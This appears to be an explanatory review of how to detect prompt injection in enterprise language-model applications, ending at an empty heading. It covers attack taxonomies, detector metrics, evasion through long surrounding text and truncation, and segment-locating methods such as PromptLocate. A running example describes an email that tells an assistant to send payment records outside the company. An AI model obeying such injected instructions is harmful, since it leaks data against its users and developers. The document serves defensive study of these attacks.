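# Detecting new prompt injection attacks in enterprise language-model applications

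## Prompt injection and the detector in front of the model

Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a language-model application received from its developer or user. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from the text so far. Companies use these models in applications that summarize documents, answer customers and, increasingly, take actions such as sending email or changing records. Many of these applications have to read text from people the company has no reason to trust, and the model may carry out instructions those people put in the text. A detector is a program that scores text for injection before the model acts on it, so the application can block the text or handle it more carefully.

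The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks, has put the attack first in every edition of its list for language-model applications, most recently in August 2026. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgment more than recorded damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, incident counts alone would leave prompt injection outside the top ten. OWASP says the counts are low because security teams work hard to block injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if companies missed attacks or did not disclose them. Working exploits do exist. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, cites one that could extract data from Microsoft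 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything.

### How an application assembles a request

A company might give its finance clerks an accounts-payable assistant that can read the shared mailbox, look up payments and send email. An email from a supplier's address has five paragraphs: a greeting, a corrected invoice total, a question about a late payment, an instruction telling the assistant to send payment records to an address outside the company, and a note about holiday hours. A clerk who has not read the email asks the assistant to summarize it. The supplier might have written the fourth paragraph, or someone else might have taken over the supplier's mailbox and written it. Either way, the writer wants the assistant to do something that neither the clerk nor the developer asked for.

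The request is everything the application sends to the model in one call. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built a small assistant for chatting with documents. It follows the usual steps. The application fills a template with the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's message, in that order, and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a formatted tool call. If it returns a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the output to the request and sends the whole request again.

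The clerk's summary therefore takes at least two calls to the model. The first request contains only the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the clerk's message, and the model responds by invoking a tool to fetch the email. The second request ends with the email, including its fourth paragraph. Many applications also search a company's document store and add passages that look relevant, which here might come from the contract with the supplier. Each request includes the content of earlier ones, so an injection that enters at the second call will still be there at the fifth unless the application removes it.

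All of this reaches the model as one string. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) writes the string as *p* || *d*, where *p* is the prompt (for simplicity, the developer's instructions and the user's message together), *d* is the data, and || joins them end to end. Software then splits the string into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Nothing in this process limits the model to following only the instructions in *p*.

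Older systems had a similar weakness. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces it to early payphones, which sent control signals as tones over the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller with the right toy whistle could telephone for free. Databases had it too. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this by passing the query and the data to the database separately, so that input cannot become a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they have no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

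Model developers wrap each part of the request in markers that name its role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give the roles different authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarize, the developer's instructions outrank the user's message, while tool results, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. Under that ranking, the model should treat the supplier's email only as text to summarize. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and only training makes the model follow them.

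Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of roles. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using identical text under different markers so that the classifiers could learn only from the marker. When run on injected text, the classifiers usually identified the role that the text imitated rather than the role in its marker. The researchers also tried 1,000 times to get an agent (a model that acts through tools) to leak data, and succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A marker around the supplier's email therefore helps somewhat, but the company cannot rely on it.

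### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user who types the text into the application. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) is an early account of these attacks on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. It covers goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the developer's task with another, and prompt leaking, where the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. In a direct injection against the accounts-payable assistant, the attacker would have to be a dishonest clerk.

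Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. They introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker puts the text into content that the application will read, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for a search to find, or send it by email. Greshake and colleagues already described the danger of an assistant that can read mail, access personal data and send mail. The supplier's email is an indirect injection, and its victim is a clerk who has done nothing unusual.

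Damianakis and Psounis formally define prompt injection in terms of a request made up of developer instructions *s*, a user message *u* and a set of data segments *d*. The attacker inserts text into *u* (direct injection) or into one of the segments in *d* (indirect injection) to get a response that violates the rules in *s* or the user's intent in *u*.

The division is less clear if the clerk pastes the email into the chat window. The injection then arrives in the user's message, although an outsider wrote it. Greshake and colleagues count such pasting as another way to deliver an injection, and under the vendor ranking, text quoted inside a user message has no authority. However, an application that checks only the channel will treat the pasted text as the clerk's own words.

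### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user, while an injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data, and the attacker works against the developer's intent. The injected instruction may look innocent, with nothing for a filter for toxic or dangerous requests to flag. Sending payment records is ordinary work in a finance department, and the supplier's email is harmful because of who is asking and where the records would go.

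Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap because, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, people define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works. An attacker who overrides a developer's instructions to get forbidden content has done both. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection. If a model has no developer instructions to override, tricking it into producing forbidden content is only a jailbreak.

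Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats it as one, whereas Willison (2024), a software developer who writes regularly on the subject, complained of people saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The definition matters in practice because many detectors learn from labeled examples. Jacob and colleagues suggest that mixing the two may be one reason existing detectors raise too many false alarms.

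They define prompt injection narrowly, treating ordinary chatbot conversation as free of it, reasoning that there is no application prompt to subvert and that users are unlikely to attack themselves. Gakh and Bahsi, by contrast, test detectors on users who try to extract the developer's instructions. Detection rates from the two papers are not comparable because they cover different attacks.

### Where a detector can sit

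A detector leaves the model and the application's powers unchanged. Training changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues, for example, taught models to ignore instructions in the data part of a request. Limiting what the application may do helps even when the model obeys the attacker. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the accounts-payable assistant's three abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside.

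If the company puts its detector on the user message, the detector checks the clerk's request for a summary and correctly lets it through. It might catch an attack by a dishonest clerk, or the attack in the email if the clerk had pasted it into the message. But it never receives an email that the application fetches itself.

To examine that email, the developer has to run the detector on each retrieved item after the application fetches it and before it is added to the request. The detector then receives the fourth paragraph along with four harmless ones. It doesn't know what the clerk asked for or what the assistant can do unless the developer includes that information. This context can matter because an honest auditor might also write to the finance department asking for payment records. The developer also has to run the detector on passages from the document store and the results of every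 other tool, or the attacker can use whichever route is left unchecked.

A detector on the model's output examines different evidence. If the injection succeeded, the output is a call to the email tool that would send payment records to an outside address. That call is much easier to recognize than the paragraph that caused it, and the application can still refuse to run the tool. But the model has already read the injection by then, and some of its effects are harder to spot than a tool call. If the attacker only wanted the summary to give a wrong invoice total, for example, the output would look normal.

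Existing toolkits offer checks on both the model's input and its output. LLM Guard, one of three open-source detection toolkits that Gakh and Bahsi compared, has input scanners that examine the user's prompt alone and output scanners that examine the prompt together with the response. The other two, Vigil and Rebuff, check for canary words, which are strings whose appearance in a response signals that the model has leaked its instructions or come under an attacker's control. Gakh and Bahsi found that both toolkits implemented this check too poorly to catch prompt leaking. Even a well-implemented check would do little against the supplier's email, because its author wants payment records rather than the developer's instructions.

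It also matters who runs the detector. Jacob and colleagues distinguish a detector that the application's developer applies to outgoing requests from one that the model provider applies to all incoming requests. The developer knows which part of the request is the email and can submit that part separately. The provider can protect customers who have never thought about injection, but its detector must also handle so much harmless chatbot conversation that even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt many users.

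### How to measure a detector's errors

Most detectors give each input a score, often an estimated probability of injection from 0 to 1, and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. In a hypothetical example, the company tests a detector on 2,100 emails, 100 of which contain an injection, and sets the threshold at 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails with an injection | 80 | 20 | 100 |
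| Harmless emails | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Some papers call it the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. So one alarm in three is false, even though the detector flags only one harmless email in fifty. Precision would be lower if attacks made up a smaller share of the mail.

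F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the table is 0.73. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, a detector that flagged all 2,100 emails would have 100% recall but an F1 of only 0.09.

Suppose the company raises the threshold to 0.9, and the detector flags 50 of the attacks and 2 of the harmless emails. Recall drops to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, while precision rises to 96%. Although F1 falls to 0.66, a company whose staff must investigate every alarm might well prefer the higher threshold.

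The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The two settings above are two points on the same curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, counting ties as half. It is 1 when some threshold separates all attacks from all harmless inputs, and 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance.

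The area under the ROC curve is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. It can mislead a company that has to choose a threshold, however, because most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high for daily use. Jacob and colleagues instead report recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On their test data, their detector caught 65.3% of attacks at that rate, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

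Recall also depends on how the attacks in the test were constructed and whether they work. Gakh and Bahsi kept only prompts that had succeeded against their own application. Public collections also include failed attacks. In two competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It can be low even when recall is low, if most of the attacks that the detector misses would have failed anyway.

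## When an attack counts as known and when it counts as new

How many attacks a detector catches depends on how closely they resemble the ones its makers had already collected. The makers may have turned those attacks into signatures, which are stored descriptions, such as text patterns or reference examples, that the detector compares with its input. They may also have trained the detector on those attacks. An attack is new to a detector if it is unlike every attack in the detector's signatures and training data, so the same email can be new to one company's detector and known to another's.

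A paragraph can share no phrase with any stored attack and still work the same way as hundreds of them, so "unlike" needs a more precise definition. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish an injection's goal (what the attacker wants the model to do), its delivery (how the text reaches the model) and its construction (how the attacker writes the text to make the model comply). In the supplier's email, the goal is to have the assistant send payment records to an outside address, and the delivery is an email that the assistant fetches. The construction is a plain command with no disguise or stated reason.

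### Ways for an attack to be new

The smallest change is new wording for a known construction. The attacker could rephrase the fourth paragraph, use a different address and ask for "remittance history" instead of payment records, and the attack would still be a plain command. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test of new wording on injections that take effect only when a stated condition holds. The researchers built training attacks from 70% of their patterns, condition words, triggers and other components, built test attacks from the remaining 30%, and checked that no strings overlapped. Their detector caught 88.0% of the test attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. A detector trained on a construction can therefore still catch it in new wording, although a company could hardly accept false alarms on nearly one in twenty harmless emails. The researchers also assembled both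 sets of components themselves, so the test attacks were probably easier to catch than attacks by strangers would be.

An attacker can also move a known construction to a new domain, format or language. The same command could sit in the supplier's contract or in a spreadsheet cell, or the attacker could write it in German. Damianakis and Psounis treat a move to the contract as a change of delivery only, but they treat translation as a change of construction because it can hide the command from an English-only check. A detector trained on English emails might fail in either case.

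An attack can be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. For example, the fourth paragraph could keep its command but also claim to come from the finance director and imitate the formatting of a system notice. This is not necessarily harder to detect, since each added part is something else for the detector to recognize. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), detection averaged about 92% on attacks that explicitly override earlier instructions, but about 37% on subtle indirect injections, where the instruction looks like a legitimate task. So a plain command can be harder to detect than an elaborate one. The supplier's email might still be detectable from its goal, since detection averaged about 99% on attacks that extract data, which often contain account identifiers or an attacker's web address.

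A new construction would make the model comply in a way that no earlier attack had used. Examples are hard to give, because an attack that one can describe in advance is already partly known, and people disagree about past cases. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an announcement of an automated attacker, reports that an early version of the system found a "novel class" of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. In the supplier's email, this would be a passage that looks like the assistant's private deliberation and concludes that it should send the records. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had already listed forged reasoning among the common strategies in a public competition, and Damianakis and Psounis classify it as fabricated dialogue, along with other words that an attacker falsely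 attributes to the assistant. Whether forged reasoning was ever a new construction depends on how finely one distinguishes between constructions.

Even an attack with familiar text can be new in its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injection together with the user's task and the system it targets. In one example, the user asks for a summary of an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to report a lower total than the one shown. In the mailbox that the accounts-payable assistant reads, such an attack would involve the same subject matter as the clerk's ordinary mail. Chang and colleagues use nine two-way distinctions, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the attacker split the attack across several inputs, and whether it makes a lasting change to the assistant's memory. Most of the nine benchmarks (standard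 test collections) they examined contained mainly visible, unconditional attacks in a single piece, and 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of the nine.

### PIAtlas and its six classes

Calling a construction new requires a list of known ones. Damianakis and Psounis built one, PIAtlas, by asking what an attacker can change in an injection while keeping its goal and delivery the same. They describe a model as making six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different part of the injected text. Each class in PIAtlas covers the ways of influencing one of these decisions. This is a simplified account of how models behave, and nobody has shown that a model makes six separate decisions.

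| Class | What the model decides | A possible change to the supplier's fourth paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | Whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks against others | It cancels the assistant's earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text comes from | Its formatting imitates a message from the developer |
| Obfuscation | How to read the text | It gives the command in code or in another language |
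| Social engineering | Whether the reasons offered justify complying | It claims that an auditor needs the records today |
| Scenario framing | What situation or role the model is in | It claims that the assistant is running in a simulation |
| Output coercion | What form the response takes | It dictates the first words of the assistant's reply |

The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Labels apply to pieces of text, so one email can have several classes. Annotators first decode any disguised text, then check for the other classes, and check for instruction manipulation last. They label a plain command as instruction manipulation alone if it fits no other class.

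PIAtlas leaves out delivery, goal and search method (such as whether a person wrote the attack by hand or a program found it). An attacker can vary all of these without changing the construction. The distinction is sometimes subtle. Hiding the fourth paragraph from the clerk in an HTML comment, which the email program doesn't display, counts as delivery because the model still receives ordinary text, but writing it in invisible Unicode characters is obfuscation because the model receives different characters.

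This classification leaves out details that matter to a company choosing a detector. Damianakis and Psounis analyzed thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products and found that none needed more than three classes. In many of them, the important trick was how the attack was delivered. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot also shows that a successful attack can use ordinary-looking text. Its instructions addressed the email's human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed them.

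Damianakis and Psounis treat the claim that six classes are enough as a hypothesis. They would add a class only for attacks that work through a mechanism outside the six, do not fit as a technique of an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and require a different kind of defense. To check the hypothesis, they compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in the six classes, judged that the other 709 described something other than construction, and found none that needed a seventh class. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instruction manipulation class includes any instruction that fits nowhere else, so an attack with an unfamiliar mechanism could be placed there without anyone noticing.

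### What the public attack collections contain

PICorpus, the collection that accompanies PIAtlas, contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets. Damianakis and Psounis started with 868,374 records and removed exact duplicates, which were nearly half, but near-copies remain. Four datasets from public competitions supply 94% of the collection, and some of their submissions are not attacks. Email assistants and the English language are overrepresented. The size of PICorpus is therefore a poor measure of its variety.

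The labels cover 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with a placeholder where the attacker's specific demand would go. Of these, 4,663 come from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by detectors and other defenses. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled every technique it found in each template and quoted the words that justified each label.

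To check the model's labels, the first author labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers or the sources. Pooled over all labels, the F1 score between the author's labels and the model's was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. However, the complete set of techniques matched for only 56% of the templates, so findings about classes are more reliable than findings about exact combinations of techniques. Only one person labeled the templates by hand, so it is unclear whether a second person would apply the definitions in the same way.

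Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine several techniques from only a few classes. The median benchmark template has three techniques from two classes, and 77% of the benchmark templates draw on only one or two classes. In the competition, however, 77% of the templates combined three or more classes. A detector tested on benchmarks will therefore face many more new combinations when attackers try to get past it.

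A second competition partly supports this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants and identified 27 strategies, with about four in an average attempt. These strategies do not correspond exactly to PIAtlas techniques, but participants commonly combined several in one attack.

The mix of classes differs as well:

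| Class | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Researchers commonly evaluate defenses for agents on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn. Each covers two to four attack classes, and none includes scenario framing. A good score on one benchmark doesn't measure how well a defense handles the classes that benchmark omits.

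Some of the differences in the table depend on how Damianakis and Psounis counted. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by repeating five wordings with 400 tool names. These templates contain essentially no obfuscation or social engineering. Without them, social engineering would appear in about half of the benchmark templates, much closer to the competition's 67%. Obfuscation would rise only to about 9%, so that difference between these collections would remain. It makes sense that people facing a detector would disguise their text, but the result comes from one competition, and the sample overrepresents submissions that got the assistant to call its email tool.

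### Whether attacks with the same construction look alike

A detector could recognize a new variant by its closeness to a stored attack if attacks built in the same way also resembled one another. Damianakis and Psounis tested this with encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. Ordinary encoders group texts mainly by meaning, so an email about payment records would get an embedding similar to those of other emails about payments, whether or not it contained an attack.

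The researchers embedded the 4,663 benchmark templates with two encoders, F2LLM and Qwen3-Embedding. They then ran F2LLM again with an instruction to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic or task. The k-means algorithm sorted each set of embeddings into 33 clusters of nearby templates, without using any PIAtlas labels. The placeholders in the templates prevented them from being grouped by the attacker's demand.

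Damianakis and Psounis compared the clusters with a grouping based on the 631 distinct sets of technique labels among the templates. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which reflects how much one can learn about a template's labels from its cluster. The score is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones, but an intermediate score is not a percentage of correct answers. They used grouping by benchmark as a baseline because benchmarks reuse techniques, so that grouping already agrees somewhat with the labels.

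| Grouping | All templates | Without Agent Security Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F2LLM, told to represent construction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| By benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| F2LLM, no instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The instruction helped, and the encoder needed no training on labeled attacks. But much of the advantage came from Agent Security Bench, which repeats the same five wordings. On the remaining templates, the instructed encoder was only slightly better than the baseline or the same encoder without the instruction.

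The instructed encoder's clusters reflected shared techniques only within a benchmark. Two templates from the same benchmark fell in the same cluster 48% of the time if they used the same techniques and 9% of the time if they did not. For templates from different benchmarks, the figure was 0.2% in both cases. A few large benchmarks probably dominate these pairs, so a more varied collection might give a better result. On this evidence, though, a detector that relies on such embeddings could recognize a variation on an attack it has stored, but not the same techniques in another author's wording.

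Near-copies are common enough for this to be useful. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks with very similar embeddings that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest of the five groups they found contained 63 attacks that differed little and together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the five groups held only 117 of the thousands of successful attacks. They note that attacks using the same strategy can look quite distinct.

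### Whether attacks form separate regions

Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that with a suitable encoder, successful injections would fall into a small number of dense regions, one for each construction, with sparse gaps between them. Paraphrasing an attack would then usually leave it in the same region. This would help detection, because a company could cover a region with enough examples from it and would know that an attack in a gap was new.

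The clustering experiment does not test this directly, since it used benchmark templates regardless of whether they succeed against any model, but its most relevant result is discouraging. Besides k-means, which always produces the number of clusters it is given, Damianakis and Psounis ran HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups separated by sparser space. With the instructed encoder, it found two groups, which barely matched the labels. With the other two encoders, it left 70% and 81% of the templates ungrouped. This may be due to the algorithm, since density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, but the regions are not obvious.

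Attacks that combine constructions are another difficulty. An attack that uses three constructions either lies between three regions, filling the gaps, or has its own region. If combinations have their own regions, there may be hundreds of them, and the 631 label sets average only about seven templates each.

Other studies give mixed evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* maps successful attacks, and the main clusters follow the harmful behavior the attacker wanted. Smaller clusters within them roughly match attack strategies, so an attack's position on the map depends partly on how it was built but more on its goal.

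Two further studies used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the target model's internal signals. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that probes often failed on types of jailbreak absent from their training data, with average accuracy typically below 70%. This suggests that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. *BASIS* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of six injection types worked on the other five, which is evidence against sharp boundaries between types. However, the six types may not be very different, since five of them resemble the attacks in Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark in which Damianakis and Psounis found only two classes. Both studies are also indirect evidence, because the conjecture concerns embeddings of the attack text, not the target model's internal signals.

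The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute as stated, because it asserts only that a suitable encoder exists, and someone can always propose another one. To test it, researchers would have to fix the encoder in advance and then collect successful attacks from authors whose work wasn't used to choose it. If the embeddings of attacks with the same construction by different authors were no closer together than those of attacks with different constructions, the conjecture would be false for that encoder. Researchers could also rewrite a successful attack in small steps until it used a different construction, and try every version on the model. If the intermediate versions kept working and their embeddings filled the space between the two regions, there would be no gap for a detector to rely on.

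## Splitting a request into segments

When a detector gives a whole document a single score, both the injection and the harmless text around it affect that score. If one paragraph of a forty-page email thread contains an injection, almost everything the detector reads is ordinary business mail. The developer can instead divide the request into segments and score each one. This makes a short injection easier to detect, but it also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and a boundary between segments may split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless.

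### Why a detector can miss a short injection

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, measured how surrounding text affects eleven freely available detectors. They ran each detector on injected passages alone and then inside commercial contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four blatant injections alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. PIGuard flagged all four alone and 54% of the contracts containing them. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's successor to PromptGuard, was much less sensitive to the surrounding text. It flagged only two of the four alone, but 90% of the contracts containing those two.

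Splitting a request can help only when the detector recognizes the injection in isolation. Heimann and colleagues also wrote five injections in the style of contract clauses. PIGuard recognized one of these in isolation, and ProtectAI v1 and Prompt Guard 2 recognized none, so no choice of segment boundaries would have made those two detectors catch any of the five.

The content of the text around an injection affects its score, as well as the length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that an injection with harmless wording scored 0.523 on ProtectAI v2 by itself, just above the usual threshold of 0.5, but 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score. The detector apparently treats coherent, harmless text as evidence that the whole input is harmless, which is wrong for an email that contains four innocent paragraphs and an injection.

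Published tests often miss this problem because their documents are short. According to *MINE* (2026), earlier work mainly used contexts of 100 to 300 words. In *LongPIBench* (2026), Liu, Jia and colleagues tested detectors on papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that ran to thousands of tokens or more. On the email threads, the original PromptGuard missed 98% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed none, but it also flagged 95% of the harmless threads. When the researchers split the inputs, smaller segments led to fewer misses and more false alarms.

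### Input limits

Many developers have to split long documents. Heimann and colleagues ran nine of their eleven detectors on windows of 512 tokens and the other two on windows of 2,048 tokens, as their vendors advised. The median contract in their main collection had about 6,300 tokens and took up 13 of the smaller windows. A detector run on only the first 512 tokens would cover about 8% of it.

Detection software that silently cuts off long inputs leaves the end unchecked, which is where an injection may work best. In the code reviews that Liu and colleagues tested without defenses, injections succeeded 53% of the time at the beginning of the input and 87% at the end.

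Very short segments also cause false positives. Heimann and colleagues scored harmless contract text at 24 different lengths, starting from two tokens. Two detectors flagged nearly everything once the text reached 16 to 24 tokens. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged many short fragments, but its flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. A threshold that works for paragraphs may be wrong for sentences, so the developer should test the detector on segments of the size it will receive.

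### Where to put the boundaries

The simplest way to split a request is by source, because the application can track where each part came from. Scoring the parts separately keeps the clerk's message from diluting the email's score and shows which source triggered an alarm. But a single source can still be a very long document.

Fixed windows limit segment length by starting a new segment every *W* tokens, regardless of content. The last segment may be very short, so Heimann and colleagues divided the last two windows evenly if the final one would be less than half full. A bigger problem is that a boundary can split the injection, leaving the command to send records in one window and the address in the next.

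Overlapping windows reduce this risk. Each window has *W* tokens and starts *S* tokens after the previous one, in the notation of *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how to divide documents for search. Consecutive windows share *W* − *S* tokens, so any passage no longer than that appears whole in at least one window. With *W* = 100 and *S* = 50, the overlap is 50 tokens, but a 400-token email needs seven windows instead of the four it would need without overlap. One detector in the contract study used 2,048-token windows with an overlap of 64, so only injections of up to about 64 tokens were guaranteed to appear whole in a window.

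The developer can also follow boundaries that are already in the text.

| Division | Segments in the supplier's email | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By source | The whole email | A long email can still hide the injection |
| Fixed windows | A new segment every 100 tokens | A boundary can cut the command in two |
| Overlapping windows | 100 tokens, starting every 50 | There are more segments to score |
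| Sentences | Each sentence | The command may take several sentences or only part of one |
| Natural units | The five paragraphs | Lengths vary, and the attacker can choose them |
| By meaning | Pieces that end where the wording changes sharply | The boundaries depend on an encoder and a threshold |

Natural units such as paragraphs, product reviews or forum comments are easy for people to interpret. Finding an injected review also identifies the account that posted it. But attackers have more control over the boundaries of these units than over those of fixed windows. The writer of the supplier's email could put the command in the same paragraph as the invoice total, or spread it over three paragraphs.

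### PromptLocate, step by step

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) place segment boundaries by meaning in *PromptLocate*. Their method finds the injected text in a document that a detector has already flagged, so that the application can remove that text and use the rest. They assume that an injection usually consists of an instruction followed by data for it to work on.

**Placing the boundaries.** PromptLocate splits the document into sentences and then looks for boundaries within each sentence. It represents each word by an embedding from a language model, averaging the embeddings of the tokens if the word has more than one. For each pair of consecutive words, it computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*:

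cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. PromptLocate inserts a boundary wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. Jia and colleagues tried five thresholds from −0.4 to 0.4 on 556 validation examples and chose 0. The similarity is a crude measure of meaning because it compares neighboring words, not the topics of whole passages.

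Detectors trained on whole documents do poorly on fragments, so Jia and colleagues retrained DataSentinel, a detector built on a language model, on 500 harmless segments and 500 that contained part of an injection. They made each injected segment by joining the beginning of a harmless text to the beginning of an injection, so the detector learned to recognize an instruction that had only just started.

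PromptLocate runs this detector on prefixes of the document (the first segment, the first two and so on) rather than on single segments, and looks for the shortest prefix that the detector flags. It finds this prefix quickly by binary search, testing a prefix about half the length of the document, then a shorter one if the detector flags it or a longer one if not. The last segment of the shortest flagged prefix presumably completes enough of an instruction to be recognizable. PromptLocate sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags what remains.

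Binary search assumes that if the detector flags a prefix, it will also flag every longer prefix. Every longer prefix does contain the same injection, but the added text can dilute it, so the detector might miss it. The search could then look in the wrong half of the document.

**Finding the injected data.** A detector that looks for instructions may overlook the data that comes with them. PromptLocate examines the text after each instruction it has found, up to the next instruction or the end of the document. It tries different places where the injected data might end and computes a contextual inconsistency score (CIS) for each. Let *t* be the application's own instruction, *B* the earlier text that PromptLocate has not set aside, *M* the segments it suspects of being injected data, and *L* the segments after them. The score is

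CIS = log P(*L* | *t*, *B*) − log P(*L* | *t*, *B*, *M*)

P(*L* | …) is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2 in the experiments, would continue the given text with *L*. The score is positive if including *M* makes *L* less likely, which suggests that *M* does not belong. PromptLocate starts with one suspected segment and adds more until the score is positive and the detector classifies the text without them as clean. If this never happens, it labels all the segments it was examining as injected.

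### The method applied to the supplier's email

Suppose PromptLocate divides the email into eight segments. The greeting, invoice total and late-payment question are in segments 1 to 4. The command to send payment records is in segment 5, the outside address is in segment 6, and the note about holiday hours is in segments 7 and 8. The detector has flagged the email as a whole.

The search first tests segments 1–4, which the detector does not flag. It then tests 1–6 and 1–5, and the detector flags both. Segment 5 is therefore the first to complete an instruction, and PromptLocate has found it in three tests. Without segment 5, the email contains an odd address but no command, so the detector no longer flags it.

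PromptLocate next checks whether segment 6 is injected data. GPT-2 might give the holiday note a log probability of −40 when it follows the first four segments directly, and −43 when the address comes in between. The score is then −40 − (−43) = 3. Because the score is positive and the detector classifies the remaining text as clean, PromptLocate labels segment 6 as injected and stops. The application can then remove only the fourth paragraph.

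The result would be worse if the command and the address formed a single segment. PromptLocate would find that segment correctly and then look for data after it, starting with the holiday note. If any segments follow the last instruction, its published rules always label at least one of them as injected. Because the first half of the note probably makes the second half more likely, the score would be negative and PromptLocate would label the whole note. Losing the holiday hours hardly matters, but if the corrected invoice total had come last, the clerk's summary would omit it.

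### How accurately PromptLocate finds injections

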